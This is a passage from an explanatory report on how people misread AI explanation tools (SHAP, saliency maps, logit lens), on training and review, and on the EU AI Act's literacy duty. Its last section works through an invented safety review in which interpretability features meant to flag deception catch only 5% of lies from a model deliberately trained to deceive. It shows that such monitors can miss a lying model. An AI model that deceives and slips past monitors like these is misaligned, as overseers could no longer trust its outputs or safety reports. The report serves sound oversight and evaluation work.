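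A stricter design would withhold any explanation that is too unstable. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) studied a milder version, using interviews and a controlled experiment to compare how showing or suppressing the uncertainty in attributions affected users' trust, perceived helpfulness and decision quality. That uncertainty came from the model's inputs, whereas SHAP and LIME scores can also change with the reference sample or the random seed. But a US lender that withholds an explanation still has to give its main reasons for a refusal, and developers need to see unstable explanations because they can be a sign of an erratic model.

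### When more information makes things worse

Cards, intervals and extra charts give people more to read, and some experiments suggest this can backfire. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a study by Bussone and colleagues in which primary care doctors used a system to diagnose balance disorders. The doctors who got a richer explanation relied on the system too much, even though they knew it could be wrong.

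*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared attributions with a placebo explanation. The attributions helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions. A trial of explanation cards would need a placebo too, perhaps a card with equally official but irrelevant text. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to the card's content or just to its presence.

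*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. If the same is true of cards, the loan card is more promising than the SHAP card, because an applicant can quickly check whether they have 100 marks in savings, while a doctor has to study the dotted lines for every feature.

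Warnings can also become boilerplate. Lin and Liu raise this objection to their own proposal, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from token ones. Günther and colleagues suggest generating cards from text templates, which would make them easy to produce but repetitive. A standard warning can have little effect, since some clinical papers state that SHAP can't show causes and then describe its scores as causes.

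*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends disclaimers and extra clicks for language models, and cites research suggesting that they reduce reliance. But people who rely less on every answer will also reject correct ones, so a fair test has to include both correct and incorrect answers.

### Using models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. If a lender uses a short list of rules or a simple points system, people can see how the model reaches a decision without relying on a separate tool that might describe it wrongly.

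For tables of data, this often reduces accuracy only a little, as the clinical comparisons with logistic regression suggest. A lender can also keep using SHAP. Günther and colleagues trained a model of 300 trees that each use only one feature, which makes the model additive. A SHAP chart for age then shows exactly how the prediction changes with age, so the lender doesn't need to warn people against reading it that way.

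People can still read too much into a transparent model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people, mostly without technical training, four kinds of explanation of logistic regression models and decision trees. For each, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart ranking features by importance can't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk of diabetes.

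Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time for a picture of how two features affect the prediction, 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for a description of the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what they couldn't learn from an explanation, with a best result of 39%, for counterfactuals. People who over-read the explanations were more confident than those who recognised the limits, and people who understood the explanations better were not significantly better at recognising the explanations' limits.

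Some of these errors may come from reluctance to choose "cannot infer", which was the right answer to every question of the second kind. Unfaithful explanations can't be the cause, because all the explanations were faithful to the models. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limitations, as explanation cards do, but they didn't test this.

Simpler models help people with some tasks. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes experiments in which 1,250 lay users predicted a model's output better when it had two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. The model was linear, so working out its output took only simple arithmetic. However, in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, practitioners did about as badly with charts of a glass-box model as with SHAP charts.

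Rudin's remedy is much harder to apply to language models, because nobody can read billions of weights in a neural network the way they can read ten in a scoring system. A bank can avoid the problem by scoring loans with a simple model, but a safety evaluator has to assess the language model the developer has built. Ordinary attribution is not an easy substitute. Sarpong and Commey call it an open problem for large language models, partly because it is unclear what to explain. The output could be one word, a whole reply or whether the answer is correct, and the "features" could be words, sentences or entire documents.

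### How the proposals compare

The table ranks the proposals by the strength of the evidence from users. The last four have about equally little.

| Proposal | Error it targets | Evidence from users | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Accepting an answer without thinking | An experiment with 199 people found less over-reliance; three designs failed in a study of 373; neither tested SHAP charts or probes | Takes time and seems more complex |
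| Readable models | Trusting an explanation that misdescribes the model | Several experiments; people predict very simple models better, but still over-read explanations | Hard to apply to language models |
| Showing or suppressing uncertainty | Treating a shaky score as exact | A controlled study, but only of uncertainty in the inputs | People can misread an interval too |
| Several explanations side by side | Treating one method's answer as the only one | Seven developers and three specialists, mostly giving their own opinions | Harder for non-specialists |
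| Saliency cards | Choosing a method because it is popular | Nine interviews about choosing a method, not about reading maps | People may not read them |
| Explanation cards | Applying an explanation beyond its limits | No test of the cards; a related study supports giving regions | Harder to make for complex models |
| Choosing a reference group | Relying on an unnoticed default | None in the studies above | A lender can choose a group that hides a factor |
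| Automatic randomised comparison | Trusting a map that ignores what the model learned | None in the studies above | A pass can look like an endorsement |
| Reporting checklist | Omitting settings that readers need | None; two worked examples | Written for experts |
| Disclosing causal assumptions | Treating a successful test as proof of a mechanism | None; two audits of papers | Can become boilerplate |

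## Can training and review prevent overconfident conclusions?

Besides changing the tool or the model, an organisation can train the people who read the output, or have someone check a conclusion before it goes into a report. A short tutorial isn't enough, since the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' exercise had one and still misread the charts. More practical teaching might do better, and Lincroft and colleagues have tried it with tools for examining the inner workings of language models.

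### Teaching people to look inside a model

Lincroft and colleagues began with a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens. A language model normally converts its activations into a predicted word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to earlier layers, so people can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

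Ten students finished, and nine of them found signs of something interesting. One was looking for gender stereotypes and typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This result is striking, but it comes from a single prompt. A general claim about the model would require many such prompts, including some with no stereotype to find, and a rule for counting the results. The student saw the difficulty and was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

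The others had similar trouble. They could ask a question and write a prompt for it, but they struggled to design an experiment that would generalise. One made more graphs than they could examine. When the researchers asked what they thought of such techniques, several had no opinion or said they trusted the logit lens because of their contact with the people running the workshop. Officials reading a safety report may also have little basis for judging it except their opinion of its authors.

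The researchers then built PatchLens, a website where people can use the logit lens and do activation patching by dragging an activation from one prompt into another. They tested it on 61 people with no formal background in AI, randomly assigning 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tutorial on how language models are built. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how these models produce text.

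| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of their understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Typical mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. Since the interval includes zero, the study shows neither that PatchLens taught less nor that the two tools taught equally well. To claim they taught equally well, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand on the largest difference too small to matter, and the whole interval would have to fit inside that limit. If they had chosen one question, the interval wouldn't fit, because it extends to 2.78 lower. With 61 people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.2 questions or more.

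The study also can't show that either tool is better than no teaching, because everyone used one of the tools and nobody took the test beforehand. The test may have favoured Transformer Explainer, because the answers to one question mentioned the model's "weights", a word that the PatchLens lessons don't use. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91.

The difference in prompts is much clearer, though it partly reflects how the tools work. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest trying one of your own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Many PatchLens users kept the form of a question from the lessons and changed the content. For example, a lesson about what the model can remember used a prompt beginning "Earlier I told you my favorite color", and one participant asked about a favourite kind of pet instead. Since the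 workshop students had struggled to design experiments, giving people a form to copy seems a sensible way to teach experimental design.

The results don't show whether these people would draw sounder conclusions, because none of the questions covered what a logit lens reading or a changed answer can prove. The table also shows that PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, although they answered fewer questions correctly. A course meant to prevent overconfidence should produce the opposite pattern, though both differences could be due to chance.

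More general lessons about AI have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru, cited by Lincroft and colleagues, found that a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's answers. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, people's scores on questions about language models fell whether they had an interactive lesson, a printed one or none.

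Testing people is a better way to judge a lesson than asking them whether it helped. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), participants found a tutorial on spotting deceptive writing useful, but they couldn't understand why certain features counted as signs of deception.

### Does a background in AI help?

Years of study might help more than a few hours of teaching. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons for them, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was. The numbers didn't show why one move was better than another,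 or which number belonged to which move.

Both groups read too much into the numbers. The AI students found them harder to understand than the plain announcements, yet judged the robot that displayed them to be more intelligent than the one that made announcements. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, although few worked out what the numbers meant. Some people without an AI background were impressed because they could not understand the numbers, and one considered the robot intelligent for that reason. The AI students' odds of giving the robot that displayed numbers a higher rank were about twice those of the other group.

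The study measured impressions of cartoon robots, not how accurately people read SHAP charts. The two groups were similar in age and education, but one came from a single university course and the other from an online marketplace for small jobs, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, the students' reaction would be dangerous in a data scientist, who might feel able to debug a model with a column of scores before checking what they measure.

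*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that wrong AI suggestions misled people with experience of AI 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, the experienced people also switched to its answer less often, 47.1% of the time compared with 51.0%. Experience may therefore have made them more sceptical in general without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Wrong suggestions explained with bar charts still misled them 59.0% of the time.

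Knowing about a specific weakness doesn't always help. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed a wrong recommendation even when they could usually do the task unaided, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand it.

Instead of training readers, a company could have a language model explain each chart to them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people SHAP, LIME and other charts with and without such an explanation. With it, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in the AI system rose by 0.26. The gains were largest among people who had used explanation tools least. The study did not test whether people understood the charts correctly or whether the systems deserved more trust, so the explanations may have taught people something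 or only reassured them.

### Training for clinicians

Medical trials have studied trained professionals, though with chatbot advice rather than attributions or probes. One of them, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%.

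The course didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped. The trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group. The gap between the two groups overstates the harm from bad advice, because the doctors who got wrong advice on three cases also missed the benefit of good advice on those cases. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

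A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors a similar task, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Warnings about specific cases can therefore help people who have already had general training. Such warnings would be hard to provide for attribution charts, because someone would need to rate how far each chart can be trusted, and researchers don't agree on how to measure that.

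Studies of explanation tools often can't isolate the effect of training users. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, for example, everyone who saw saliency maps also got a tutorial on them. None of the studies above compared trained and untrained readers of an attribution chart or a probe, and none gave training to auditors or fraud analysts.

### The AI literacy duty in the EU

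Article 4 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires companies that supply AI systems or use them at work to take some action on training. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal that would have replaced this duty with encouragement.

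Legislators kept the AI Act's duty on AI literacy but weakened it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that companies must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to Digital Policy Alert, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

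Under the EU AI Act, AI literacy measures have to suit the staff's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they use the AI. But the Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. The definition doesn't mention explanation tools, so a bank could probably comply with a general course that never explains what background data is. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and an example of how to interpret these tools' explanations would be useful.

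### Reviewing a safety conclusion

A review can correct a misleading sentence before anyone outside the team reads it, whereas training has to reach every reader. Lincroft and colleagues set a good example by calling their test results inconclusive instead of writing that they had found no difference. Safety evaluators face the same choice when they find nothing with a tool.

Suppose a developer's safety report contains this invented sentence: "Interpretability analysis found no deceptive features." Many readers would take it to mean that the model is honest. A team could check whether its evidence supports that by following six steps:

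1. Write down the claim before running the analysis.
2. State which result would refute it.
3. Record the settings.
4. Run a null comparison.
5. Look for evidence from a different method.
6. Ask someone outside the team to restate what the analysis showed.

The claim that a model shows no deception could mean that no feature has a label about deception, that such features stayed inactive during a test, or that the model never deceives anyone. Suppose the team makes a claim it can check, such as "The model told no lies in the 2,000 replies of our safety test." A single confirmed lie would refute this. The team also needs a rule for when to abandon the method, such as withdrawing the claim if the features catch fewer than 90% of known lies. Without such a rule, a tool that can't detect lies at all would always seem to support the claim.

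The team uses a sparse autoencoder on one layer and finds 12 features labeled "deception". It sets the threshold at the highest level that any of them reached in 10,000 honest replies. None of the 12 passes it in the 2,000 test replies. The team has to record the threshold because it affects how to interpret that result. If 1% of honest replies normally passed the threshold, 2,000 replies should produce about 20 false alarms, and having none would suggest a fault, such as reading the wrong layer.

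**The null comparison.** When a tool finds something, the usual check is whether it would find as much in a random network. When it finds nothing, the team also has to check whether it would find anything in a model that lies. So the team trains a copy of the model to hide a habit, collects 200 of its lies, and discovers that the 12 features catch only 10 of them, or 5%. At that rate, if 30 of the 2,000 test replies were lies, the chance of missing them all would be

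$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\%.$$

Even this is optimistic, because one model's lies may resemble one another, and features that miss the first may miss the rest.

The team then picks 20 random sets of 12 other features and chooses each set's threshold in the same way. Six of these sets catch at least 10 of the 200 lies, so the p-value is $(6+1)/(20+1)$, or 0.33. The team can't show that its "deception" features respond to lying. They may respond to something else about those 200 conversations, such as their unusual subject.

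A second autoencoder trained on the same activations could easily share the first one's faults. The team gets more independent evidence by choosing 200 of the 2,000 replies at random and checking them by hand against the facts the model had. It finds no false statements. If 30 of the 2,000 replies contained false statements that a checker would recognise, a random sample of 200 would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time. This result is better evidence against there being 30 such replies than the features' failure to activate. The check can't catch a reply that misleads people without saying anything false.

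In an outside review, someone who didn't do the work reads the record and writes down what it shows. If they write "the model is honest", the team should reword the record, even if it thinks the reader was careless, because later readers will probably make the same mistake. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people were poor at recognising what they couldn't learn from an explanation.

The evidence in this example would support the following:

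> None of the 12 sparse autoencoder features labelled "deception" passed our threshold in 2,000 test replies. This is not evidence that the model was honest, because the same features detected only 10 of 200 known lies from a model we trained to deceive, and 6 of 20 random sets of features detected at least as many. We also checked 200 of the test replies by hand and found no false statements.

A one-line summary for the company's board could read, "We could not determine from our interpretability analysis whether the model was deceptive." Both versions keep the limits next to the result. Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens to do the same because they expected people would not connect a result with a caveat they read elsewhere.

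If the 12 features had caught 190 of the 200 known lies and the random sets had caught only a few, the team could have written that it would probably have caught any lie of that kind in the test.

### Which of these steps have been tested?

Researchers have tested whether some of the steps expose bad results, but apparently no one has tested whether the whole procedure leads people to better conclusions.

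| Step | Borrowed from | Evidence with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim first | Medicine, where researchers register trials in advance | None in the studies above |
| State what would refute it | Statistics | None in the studies above |
| Record the settings | Reporting checklists in medicine and other sciences | Worked examples, but no test with readers |
| Run a null comparison | Statistics | Tested: it has exposed misleading results from saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders |
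| Use a different method | Ordinary scientific practice | Individual cases, such as the training data that confirmed why Claude answered in the wrong language |
| Get an outsider to restate it | Financial model validation, where people who didn't build a model challenge it | None in the studies above |

Safeguards borrowed from other fields, such as registering a prediction in advance, may work less well for interpretability. A medical trial takes months and leaves records, so it is hard to register one after seeing the results, but a team can run a probe in minutes and write its prediction after looking at the scores. To prevent this, a reviewer could require the team to test its claim on replies that someone else has withheld until then. Outside reviewers also need enough independence to call a result inconclusive when the company would prefer to call it reassuring.

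A failed null comparison, like the one in the example, is more informative than a successful one, because a model that researchers trained to lie may be easier to detect than one that learned to lie by accident.

Researchers might also object that writing the claim first would stifle discovery. Nobody would have predicted that a model would give "steward" as the counterpart of "pilot", and the student found it by trying things out. The procedure allows this kind of exploration, as long as the team doesn't report what it finds as a conclusion. The student could write down the claim that the model associates women with junior jobs, choose 50 new pairs of jobs, decide how many would have to fit the pattern, and only then run the prompts.
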